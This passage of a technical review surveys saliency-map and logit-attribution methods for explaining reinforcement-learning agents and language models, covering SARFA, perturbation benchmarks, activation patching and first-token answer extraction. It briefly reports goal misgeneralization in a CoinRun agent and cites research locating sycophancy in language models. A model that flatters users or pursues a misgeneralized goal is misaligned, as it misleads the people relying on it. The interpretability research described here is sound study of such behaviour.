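The method did pass a test with a known answer. The researchers trained agents to copy a strong player's moves and added a row of pixels to the screen that gave away the player's most likely move. Control agents got random pixels instead. Nobody could tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games and showed which agents relied on the hints. In a survey of 31 students, 35.5% said the control agent had the more robust strategy after watching plain videos of Breakout, and 58.1% did after watching the same videos with maps. However, a hint that gives away the move should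 change the logits relative to one another, so this test doesn't show how the method treats features that raise all of them.

Greydanus and colleagues also used the critic's map to infer behaviour. In one Breakout game, the far left of the wall suddenly became bright in that map and stayed bright for the next 70 frames, and they concluded that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode". The map is only indirect evidence of what the agent was aiming at, because the critic doesn't choose the moves. However, the critic shares most of the network with the actor, which does choose them, so a feature that affects one may well affect the other.

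Wang and colleagues' maps for Enduro separate the two parts of an action value, the state value and the advantage, rather than an actor and a critic. The advantage alone is enough to choose the action. The maps show gradients, not the effect of hiding a region.

Wang and colleagues also report that in the game Seaquest, a network trained in the standard way had an average state value of about 15 but an average action gap of only about 0.04. If blurring a patch lowered every action value by 1% of the state value, the change of 0.15 would be nearly four times the gap, but the agent would still take the same action.

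### An actor and a critic that disagree

Most of these examples don't show whether the difference between the two maps matters for predicting what an agent will do. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a case in which it does. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

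They then examined the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A gradient map of the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

Finally, they let the agent pass through the end wall. In a typical game, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that sought the highest estimate would have stopped there or come back. The agent instead kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The gradient map correctly suggests that the wall raises the estimate, but someone who used it to explain the agent's movements would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

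Langosco and colleagues describe this as the actor and the critic having learned different goals. More simply, the critic's estimates may have been low beyond the wall only because the agent had never been there during training and the images were unfamiliar. Either way, the value estimate did not explain the agent's movement. The disagreement would go unnoticed in ordinary levels because "go to the wall" and "go right" lead to the same place.

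*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect different features. A state's value depends on everything still to come in a level, while the best next action may be the same in many levels. The ideal features for predicting value distinguish states with different values, but they can merge two states that have the same value but different best actions. For example, two junctions might both be worth 1,500 points, with the left corridor better at one and the right at the other. In the paper's example, the critic's ideal features don't contain enough information to pick the best action, and an agent limited to those features does best by always taking the same action.

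Sharing a network doesn't remove this conflict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general account of the field, warns that when the critic's errors dominate training, the shared features may become good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy.

### SARFA

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) proposed a map that focuses on the chosen action. Their method, Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), is for agents that take the action with the highest value. In one example, the chess program Stockfish moves a white bishop and traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but taking it off the board makes all of White's moves worse by roughly the same amount. The formulas of Greydanus and colleagues therefore mark it as important, as does an earlier method by Iyer and colleagues, which records the change in the value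 of the chosen action.

SARFA removes one feature at a time and compares the action values before and after, written Q and Q′. If a* is the chosen action, the calculation has three steps:

1. *Specificity.* Apply the softmax function to Q and to Q′ to get the probabilities P(a*) and P′(a*), and take the difference Δp = P(a*) − P′(a*). A feature that changes every action value equally has a Δp of zero.
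2. *Relevance.* Leave out a* and apply the softmax to the remaining actions, before and after. Measure how far the second distribution is from the first with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if they are identical. Then calculate K = 1 / (1 + D), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the other actions change relative to one another.
3. *Combination.* The feature's importance is the harmonic mean of the two results, S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is low if either of them is low.

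The first step solves the problem of the white queen. The second step, relevance, is harder to justify. Puri and colleagues use it to exclude a black pawn whose removal would raise the value of a different bishop move without changing the value of the chosen one. But it also counts against a feature that decides the choice by lowering the value of a rival action, such as the ghost in the upper corridor of the three-way junction.

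SARFA is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies all action values by 10, which does not change the choices of an agent that follows argmax. But SARFA's softmax has no temperature setting, so larger values make its probabilities more extreme. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) describes the scale of reward as the inverse of a temperature, but in that method the agent chooses at random with probabilities that depend on the scale. For an argmax agent, the softmax is used only in the explanation, not in choosing actions.

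Applying SARFA's formulas to the three-way junction, where left scores 10.0, right 9.8 and up 9.5, shows how much this can matter:

| Rewards multiplied by | Ghost in right corridor | Ghost in upper corridor | High game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0 |

In every row, the program turns left, and removing either ghost would change the turn. But the upper ghost goes from being the more important of the two to having almost no importance. The relevance step causes this reversal, not the specificity step. Removing the upper ghost shifts nearly all the remaining probability from right to up, which reduces K to 1/31 at the largest scale. In the specificity step, as the rewards grow, Δp approaches 1 for any feature whose removal changes the choice and 0 for any other, as one would want for an argmax agent.

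The scale problem doesn't arise for the Atari agents that Puri and colleagues used to test SARFA. These agents came from Greydanus and colleagues and output logits, so the softmax gives their actual action probabilities. The objection to the relevance step still applies.

The main evidence for SARFA comes from chess. Puri and colleagues gave 40 fairly strong players 15 puzzles with either no saliency map or one of three kinds.

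| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.7% | 72.4% | 40.8% | 24.6% |
| Average time (seconds) | 77.5 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 102.3 |

Players did worse with the maps from methods other than SARFA than with no map. In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's rankings of the pieces scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 means every important piece ranks above every unimportant one and 0.5 is chance. The score was still 0.92 after the researchers removed a random piece that the experts considered unimportant.

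These are good results for a chess tutor because they show that the maps are useful to people, but they don't show that the maps are faithful to Stockfish. SARFA also can't mark an empty square as important, because it only removes pieces. It removes them one at a time, so it can miss pieces that matter only in combination.

*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared attribution methods by how well they agreed with agents' actions. A simple occlusion method scored higher than SARFA in a simplified Pac-Man game (0.66 against 0.52) and in Breakout (0.46 against 0.34), and the two were about equal in Space Invaders. When little food was left in the Pac-Man game, SARFA tended to highlight features that mattered for other actions. The paper suggests that K dominated in these cases, but does not explain why the amount of food would matter.

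### Testing maps against values and advantages

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for explaining Atari agents*, tested whether a map that explains action values well also explains advantages. They trained one agent on each of four games: Pac-Man (their name for *Ms. Pac-Man*), Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Each agent estimates an action value for every action. They then compared five methods on 1,000 states from each game:

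- *Occlusion Sensitivity* slides a square of a single colour across the frame and records how much the value of the chosen action falls.
- *Noise Sensitivity* is the method of Greydanus and colleagues, applied to action values instead of logits.
- *RISE* hides random parts of the frame many times and gives each pixel the average value the agent computed when that pixel was visible.
- *LIME* divides the frame into segments, deletes different combinations of them and fits a simple model that predicts the result from the segments left.
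- *SARFA* works as described above, with black circles covering parts of the frame.

To score a map, they started with a hidden frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those the map ranked highest. After each step, they recorded an output of the network. If the map ranks the pixels that matter highest, the output should rise early, so the area under the curve should be large. They drew one curve for the value of the chosen action, divided by its value for the full frame, and another for its advantage, which they calculated as its value minus the unweighted average value of all actions.

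With frames that started out black, the results for Occlusion Sensitivity, SARFA and a map of random numbers were as follows:

| Game | Value: occlusion | Value: SARFA | Value: random | Advantage: occlusion | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
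| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

In all four games, Occlusion Sensitivity does better than SARFA on values and worse on advantages. In Breakout, Occlusion Sensitivity scores below a random map on advantages, and SARFA scores below one on values. This is the clearest evidence from trained agents that a good explanation of a value estimate can be a poor explanation of how the actions compare.

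The maps differed in a way that fits these results. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined for Pac-Man highlighted the on-screen score, while maps from all the other methods frequently did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but the rules don't require a player to know it to choose a move.

These numbers should be treated with caution for several reasons. The value curves end at 1, so an area of 3.08 suggests that partly uncovered frames often got much higher values than the complete frame, and the values of such unfamiliar inputs may not mean much. The results also varied widely between states. For advantages in Pac-Man, the standard deviation was 1.6 for Occlusion Sensitivity and 0.8 for SARFA, while their averages differed by only 0.47. That difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance over 1,000 independent states, but consecutive moments of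 a game are not independent, and there was only one agent per game.

The colour used to hide pixels also affected the scores. When the test started from random noise instead of a black frame, a random map had the highest advantage score in Frostbite (0.40, against 0.38 for the best real method) and in Space Invaders (0.89 against 0.87). These margins are tiny, so it is safer to conclude that the real maps did no better than chance. Huber and colleagues then switched Occlusion Sensitivity to grey squares and SARFA to blurred circles, and both beat the random map on advantages in those two games. But on the test with black frames, most of their scores fell, often to about the level of a random map. A map can therefore score well partly because its method hides pixels in the same way as the test.

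Comparing Noise Sensitivity with the second version of SARFA largely avoids this problem. Both blur circular patches, though of slightly different sizes, so they differ mainly in how they turn changes in the outputs into an importance score. This version of SARFA scored higher on advantages in all four games and with both kinds of starting frame, but neither method was consistently better on values. This supports the idea that SARFA's formula, and not just its black circles, helps it pick up differences between actions.

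Huber and colleagues also randomized the networks' weights layer by layer, starting with the output layer, as in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The output layer turns the network's internal features into action values, so a map that explains a choice should change considerably when that layer is randomized. Maps from Noise Sensitivity changed comparatively little. Using black circles instead of blur made hardly any difference, but measuring only the change in the chosen action's value made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

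A likely reason is that a sum of squared changes over all actions mostly measures how much the internal features changed. A random output layer turns large internal changes into large output changes, so the same patches remain bright. The corrected version at least explains the value of the right action, but it still includes whatever that value has in common with the values of the other actions.

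The advantage score also doesn't show whether the choice changed. Suppose a partly uncovered frame at the three-way junction gives left a value of 5, right 6 and up −20. The average is −3, so left has an advantage of 8, compared with about 0.23 in the full frame. This appears on the curve as a strong result for left, but the agent would go right. A direct test would record, at each step, whether the agent still takes the original action.

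### Changing the game instead of the picture

A blurred or blackened frame rarely corresponds to a situation in the game. To test the explanations that researchers draw from saliency maps, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, therefore changed the game itself. They used versions of Atari games in which they could, for example, move an enemy and have the game draw a normal frame. They also found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

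The researchers first tested the claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. Saliency maps are often bright around a gap in the bricks. If the agent had learned to recognise gaps, the bright area should move with the gap. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways and also mirrored the wall, sometimes along with the ball and paddle. The bright area did not reliably follow the gap, so the brightness around the gap depended heavily on the gap's position. This weakens the "tunneling mode" explanation, although the agents and training method differed from those behind the original claim.

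The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the maps were often as bright over the score display as over the player's figure. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it at one number or replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward in every case, usually because it died early, but the maps' brightness over the score display hardly changed. The correlations between the changes in reward and brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

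The maps correctly marked the score display as important to this agent, but they didn't show how the agent used it or how badly it would play without it. The result also shows the risk of judging maps by the rules of a game, because an agent can learn to use a score display even when the game doesn't require it, perhaps as a clock to track its place in a memorised route. Huber and colleagues reasonably took the score's absence from SARFA's Pac-Man maps as a good sign, since a player doesn't need the score, but only changing the display and watching the agent's moves can rule out that the agent uses it.

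In the third test, enemies near the player in Amidar seemed brighter than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their experiments show that a plausible interpretation of a map needs a separate test, but don't measure how often a map identifies the reason for a single move, because they compare brightness with positions or total reward.

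Common practice had changed little by 2025. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that studies typically draw maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most of the experiments still use Atari games.

### Masks trained to preserve the choice

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) used a method called VisionMask in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. Instead of hiding one patch after another, they leave the agent unchanged and train a second network to produce a mask for each possible action. Each mask gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the original remains visible, and background fills in the rest.

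Training has four aims. The agent should still take its original action when given the frame with that action's mask applied. The masks for the other actions should make the original action less likely. The part a mask hides should not help the agent choose, so an agent given only that part should assign all actions about the same probability. Each mask should leave only a small area visible, because otherwise the network could succeed by leaving the whole frame visible.

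The researchers measured how often the agent took the same action for the masked frame as for the original. This measure records the agent's choice directly, unlike the advantage curves. The table gives the percentages for VisionMask and four other methods. One of these, Explainer, also trains a network to produce masks, but its developers designed it for image classifiers, and it treats all the other answers as a single group.

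| Environment | VisionMask | Explainer | RISE | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9 | 92.2 | 80.5 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Enduro | 98.7 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 | 95.3 | 92.0 | 44.8 | 44.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 | 97.6 | 92.6 | 42.4 | 46.1 |
| VizDoom (3D shooter) | 87.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 75.2 |
| Highway driving | 98.1 | 95.0 | 82.5 | 97.6 | 92.7 |

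The large gaps partly reflect the methods' different purposes. VisionMask trains directly on what this test measures. SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues produce importance scores. Using these scores directly as a mask hides most of the frame if they are low, even if their order is correct. RISE does well because its maps are almost uniform, so they hide little selectively. The comparison with Explainer is fairer, and VisionMask leads it by 1 to 9 percentage points. Some of this lead may come from VisionMask's different way of limiting the visible area.

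Two other tests use only the ranking of pixels by importance. One adds pixels to an empty frame and the other deletes them from the full frame, both starting with the most important, while recording the probability of the original action. In Ms. Pac-Man, VisionMask scored 62.8 for adding pixels and SARFA 15.6, where higher is better. For deleting pixels, where lower is better, VisionMask scored 17.0 and SARFA 18.8. SARFA was within three points of VisionMask on deletion in every environment except Super Mario Bros. SARFA removes features one at a time, so it can find pixels whose loss disturbs the decision, but it can't test whether the highlighted pixels are enough to produce the decision by themselves.

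A trained mask can mislead because the mask network learns which patterns of visible pixels make the agent take a given action, and a pattern may produce that action for a different reason from the one behind the original choice. If the agent takes the same action on the masked frame as on the full frame, that doesn't prove it relied on the same pixels in both.

In some examples, Zuo and colleagues removed highlighted objects from the original picture. In Super Mario Bros, the agent moved left next to a carnivorous plant, and the mask highlighted the plant. With the plant gone, the agent jumped to the right. In Seaquest, the agent stopped firing when they removed a shark that was following it. Because both edits changed the action itself, they are better evidence about the decision than a change in a value estimate would be. The researchers also showed masks for nine decisions to 63 people.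 Over 89% found the masks helpful for understanding the agent, but they saw no other kind of map for comparison.

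## Attribution to logits inside language models

A game-playing agent usually has a handful of actions, but a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Its final calculation is still simple enough for researchers to split a token's logit among the parts of the network using only multiplication and addition.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text and updates it layer by layer. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, and *feed-forward blocks* process each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list instead of replacing it, so the final list h at the last token is a sum:

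h = c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ.

Here c₀ is the list the network starts with, and each of the other terms is what one part added. Substituting this sum into the formula for the logit of a token with output vector wᵢ, zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, gives

zᵢ = bᵢ + wᵢ · c₀ + wᵢ · c₁ + … + wᵢ · cₙ.

*Direct logit attribution* credits part k with wᵢ · cₖ. For the difference between tokens i and j, one subtracts the two sums term by term:

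zᵢ − zⱼ = (bᵢ − bⱼ) + Σₖ (wᵢ − wⱼ) · cₖ.

If part k raises both logits by the same amount, wᵢ · cₖ equals wⱼ · cₖ, so its term in the logit difference is zero. *For What Reason?* (2026) calls the vector wᵢ − wⱼ the "logit difference direction".

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how a model completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Mary and John are out shopping and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary". Suppose part A of a network detects that a name is likely to come next and raises the logits of both names by 3, while part B distinguishes between them. The rest of the network gives a slightly higher logit to John, whose name appears twice.

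| | Mary | John | the | Mary − John | Mary − the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the network | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Part A | +3.0 | +3.0 | 0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| Part B | +1.5 | −1.0 | 0 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Attributing the logit of "Mary" gives part A twice as much credit as part B. Attributing the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits gives part A no credit, which is right for explaining why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John". Without part A, "Mary" would still lead "John" by 2.0, but its logit would be only 2.5 and the model would write "the". Part A is therefore the reason the model wrote a name at all, and only the comparison with "the" shows this.

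The calculation leaves out normalisation. GPT-2 small, the model that Wang and colleagues studied, subtracts the mean of the numbers in h and divides by their spread before multiplying h by the output vectors. The split is still exact if one treats the spread as fixed, but removing a part changes the spread. If it fell by 10%, the contributions of all the remaining parts would grow by about 11%, which the attribution doesn't predict. Apart from the constant terms, this rescaling is the same for every token, so it acts like a change of temperature and affects the probabilities but not the order of the logits. Wang and colleagues ignored the scaling in one analysis because the corrections they tried were complicated and gave similar results. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also leaves normalisation out of its derivation.

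A larger limitation is that direct logit attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final logits. In the mechanism Wang and colleagues found, some attention heads copy a name to the output, and other heads steer them away from the repeated name. The steering heads affect the choice through the copying heads, so direct attribution credits their effect to the copying heads.

Removing a part can also have less effect than its contribution suggests, because other parts may take over. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that usually copy names, they found "backup" heads that started copying them instead. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) mentions a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss. If backups did the same for part B, removing it would reduce Mary's lead from 2.0 to 1.25. Subtracting the 2.5 attributed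 to part B would wrongly predict that the model switches to John.

### Copying activations between runs

*Activation patching* tests a part of the model by changing its values. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the model's internal values, then runs the second and records the output. In a third run, the researcher uses the second prompt again but replaces one part's values with those saved from the first. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Unlike direct attribution, activation patching includes effects that pass through later parts.

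Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying values from the prompt with the right answer tests whether a part is sufficient to restore that answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the part is necessary. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one has no effect.

Researchers also have to choose how to measure the change. The next table applies four measures to the Mary and John example. Here the example uses whole or partial removal instead of copying, and assumes the three tokens are the only options.

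| Change | Mary's logit | Mary − John | Probability of Mary | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.79 | Mary |
| Part A removed | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.26 | the |
| Part B removed | 4.0 | −0.5 | 0.31 | John |
| Part B halved | 4.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 | Mary |

The level of a single logit is arbitrary, as Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out for image classifiers. A patch that added 10 to every logit would appear to have a large effect on any single logit, but it would leave the output probabilities unchanged.

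Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference because, they argue, a head that boosts all names shouldn't count as part of the mechanism for choosing between two of them. They usually divide the change by the full difference between the two original runs, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the patch completely restored the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust this measure most, but they warn that it can improve even when the model gets no better at finding the right answer. When the model has the wrong prompt, the wrong answer has a high logit, and a patch may lower it simply by disrupting the network. They recommend checking the individual logits too. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) notes that patches can favour the correct answer to a multiple-choice question by lowering the logits of the incorrect options.

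According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide the effect of heads that lower it. Wang and colleagues had found two such heads in GPT-2 small, which work against the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the roles of the names in the prompt, the probability of the original answer was already only 0.03, so these heads could not lower it much further. One of the two fell below their detection threshold when they measured probability, but both stood out when they used logit difference.

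The choice of measure can also change which part of a text seems to matter. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward blocks at the tokens that name a landmark or other subject. The effects at the last of these tokens added up to 4.33 times those at the middle ones when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

Of the four measures, only the top token directly records what a greedy model writes. It misses any effect that leaves the top token unchanged, such as the halving of part B. It can also make one part look solely responsible because that part's contribution happened to be enough to change the token when added to the others. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using it to explore a network, where many parts make small contributions, but consider it well suited to confirming a finished explanation.

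### When a change in logits changes the answer

The link between the normalised logit difference and the choice is simple when there are two possible answers. Let d₀ be the difference before patching, which is positive, and d₁ the difference in the run that supplied the copied values, which is negative. If the patch covers a fraction R of the distance, the new difference is d₀ + R(d₁ − d₀), and the answer changes when

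R > d₀ / (d₀ − d₁).

If the two runs favor opposite answers by the same margin, the threshold is one half. A patch that covers 40% of the distance between them on every prompt would never change the answer, and one that covers 60% would always change it.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, report both measures. They gave models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". In Gemma-3-12B, copying the values of ten heads covered only 58% of the distance on average, but 91% of the answers changed. This is close to what the formula would give if most prompts were just past the threshold. They counted a change only if "dog" and "cat" together had a probability of at least 0.30. Without this condition, a patch that wrecked the output could be counted as changing the answer. Even with it, a third token could sometimes have been the most probable.

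In other experiments, large effects on logits came with small effects on answers. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) added a vector to the activations of a Qwen model to influence its answers to moral questions. The logit difference moved by 2.24 on average in one set of questions, but accuracy over the whole test rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%. More than 3.7% of answers may have changed, since changes from right to wrong cancel out changes from wrong to right in the accuracy figure. The logit differences may also have been so large at the start that the shift left most answers unchanged.

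*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) counts an intervention of this kind as effective if it moves the logit difference by at least 0.2 in the intended direction. The paper describes the shift needed to change the output as uncertain and probably dependent on the task. The shift needed also depends on the prompt, since a shift of 0.2 would overturn a lead of 0.1 but not Mary's lead of 2.0. The action gap matters in game-playing agents for the same reason.

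Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on copying the last word of a repeated four-word sequence, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time. Removing one of the five most important attention heads lowered the right word's log probability by 0.41 on average, equivalent to cutting the probability by about a third. Huang argues that such a drop can leave every top token unchanged, but doesn't count how many changed.

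Huang also found an error in existing code that was meant to remove one head at a time. The code set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had already mixed the results of all its heads. None of the five heads that seemed most important with this code were among the top five after the correction, so a real effect on the logits can be attributed to the wrong part of the model.

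*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that logit attribution can predict a change of token. The study computed attributions in Llama-3.2-1B for both the output logit and the score of a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a concept such as sentiment from the network's internal values. Removing the features that only the logit attribution found changed the top token every time, while removing those that only the probe attribution found never did. However, the logit-only group was usually larger, by a factor of about 1.9 on average with one outlier excluded. The study also removed each group's features together, so the result doesn't show that the size of a single feature's attribution score predicts anything.

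*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) shows that the size of an attention head's contribution to the right answer's logit is, alone, a poor guide to how much the written answer depends on that head. It examined heads that help a model find a fact in a long text. Some contributed strongly to the logit, but mostly by drawing on parts of the text that didn't contain the fact, and removing them harmed the written answers no more than removing random heads did. Other heads contributed by similar amounts but drew on the relevant passage, and removing them made the answers much worse.

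Zeng and colleagues used direct logit attribution to decide where to intervene. In their tests, the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, for example about whether to answer in English or French. For the most probable first token, they found the attention heads in which the user's instruction contributed more to the logit than the system's. They then strengthened the system's instruction and weakened the user's in those heads. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that followed the system prompt rose from 6.8% to 83.5%.

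An attribution for the first token can therefore help change a whole answer. But Zeng and colleagues attributed the token's own logit, not the difference between it and the logit of an English alternative, so a head that raised the logits of all sentence openings could also have qualified. The size of the improvement also depends on how strong the edits are, and they favour the system prompt wherever they are made.

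### Who chooses the rival

Mary and John are obvious candidates because both are in the sentence. Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. If those two names were the only options, a lead of 3.56 would give the right name a probability of 97%. But its average probability was 49%, and most of the rest probably went to tokens other than the two names.

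Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let GPT-2 small write its answer to 300 prompts of this type. Its first word was the right name in 79.7% of them. Their prompts differed from those of Wang and colleagues, so the gap between 99.3% and 79.7% isn't an exact measure of how often a third word scored highest, but it shows why comparing two names shouldn't stand in for checking the written answer. The result also depended heavily on the wording. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. An internal feature linked to cryptographic keys was strongly active on the failed prompts, but removing it didn't improve accuracy on the "keys" prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

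Researchers can compare the chosen token with an average of the alternatives instead of a single rival. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied how models state their confidence in ten categories, such as "highly likely". It subtracts the mean logit of the other nine categories from the logit of the category the model originally chose. As with the average over corridors in the maze, a very unlikely category counts as much as the runner-up. The study also records how often the top token changes, which avoids this problem but misses logit shifts too small to change the top token.

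Another option is the chosen token's log probability, which contrasts the token with all its alternatives at once. This measure doesn't require choosing a single alternative, but it can't separate the reasons for writing a name at all from the reasons for writing Mary rather than John.

Explanations based on one pair of tokens may not apply to another pair. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a method to find a small set of directions in a network's internal values that controlled whether the model, when applying a rule, answered "dog" or "cat". Changing the values along these directions almost always switched the answer. The same change had almost no effect when the rule used a different pair of words. The directions explained the choice between "dog" and "cat", but not how the model applied the rule.

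One can also attribute the difference zᵢ − zⱼ to the words of the prompt, either by taking its gradient with respect to each input token or by deleting a token and measuring how the difference changes. Yin and Neubig proposed contrastive explanations of this kind for language models in 2022. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", an attribution of the logit for "are" may highlight any word that makes a verb likely. An attribution of the difference between "are" and "is" should highlight "keys", because a plural subject takes "are". Comparing "are" with "were" changes the explanation, which then has to come from something other than the plural, such as the tense of the surrounding text.

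### One answer with several spellings

The tokens "A" and "a" can both stand for the first option in a multiple-choice test, but they have separate logits. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports many cases in which combining such spellings changed the top answer. Suppose the probabilities are 0.30 for "B", 0.25 for "A", 0.15 for "a" and 0.02 for "b". The most probable token is "B", but the first option totals 0.40 and the second 0.32.

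Which option the model chose depends on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, it writes "B", so an attribution that combines the spellings would explain an answer the model didn't give. With sampling, the first option is more likely, so comparing only "A" and "B" gives the wrong order.

To explain the combined answer, one can use the score

s(A) = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ),

where the sum runs over all spellings of A. The difference s(A) − s(B) is the logarithm of the ratio of the two total probabilities at a temperature of 1, and any amount added to all logits cancels. Adding up the logits themselves is not equivalent. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* describes its procedure as a sum of logits, although its example adds probabilities. A sum of logits corresponds to a product of probabilities. If "B" has a probability of 0.60, "b" 0.001, "A" 0.10 and "a" 0.05, the products are 0.0006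 and 0.005. The sum of logits would favour the first option, even though the second is four times as likely.

Spaces cause a similar problem, because many tokenizers have different tokens for a letter with and without a space in front. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares two ways of tokenizing the end of the prompt and the option letter that follows.

### First tokens and written answers

Researchers often read the answer to a multiple-choice question from the logits of the first token and ignore everything but the option letters. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) does this with the letters A to D because extracting answers from free text is sensitive to formatting and verbosity. The method always produces an answer, even if the model would have started its reply with "The" or "Sure". *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* argues that the relative probabilities of the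 letters are still meaningful then, as long as the model is reasonably good at following instructions.

That is an assumption about what the model would write later. A model could rank "B" above "C" as a first token, begin with "The answer is" and then write "C". An attribution of the first-token difference between "B" and "C" would then explain an answer the model did not give. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that first-token probabilities do not match the text answers of instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) cites their paper.

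*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared the answer read from the logits with the generated answer on four sets of questions, and found that the two agreed closely in the OLMo-2 models. The table gives the range of agreement across the four sets for the original model and for one that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of instruction training.

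| Model | Prompt format | Same answer | Different answer | No readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Plain text | 99.2–99.7% | 0.0–0.4% | 0.0–0.4% |
| Original | Chat | 99.7–99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.3% |
| Fine-tuned | Plain text | 98.8–99.6% | 0.0–0.6% | 0.0–0.4% |
| Fine-tuned | Chat | 99.5–99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.2% |

The few remaining cases were ties. These figures show that the mismatch isn't inevitable, even after some instruction training. Other models and prompts still need to be checked, because when a model explains itself before answering, its first token isn't the answer. The check takes little effort. Before using the logits to explain anything, one lets the model write its answers and counts how often they agree with the logits.

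### What tests of generated text measure

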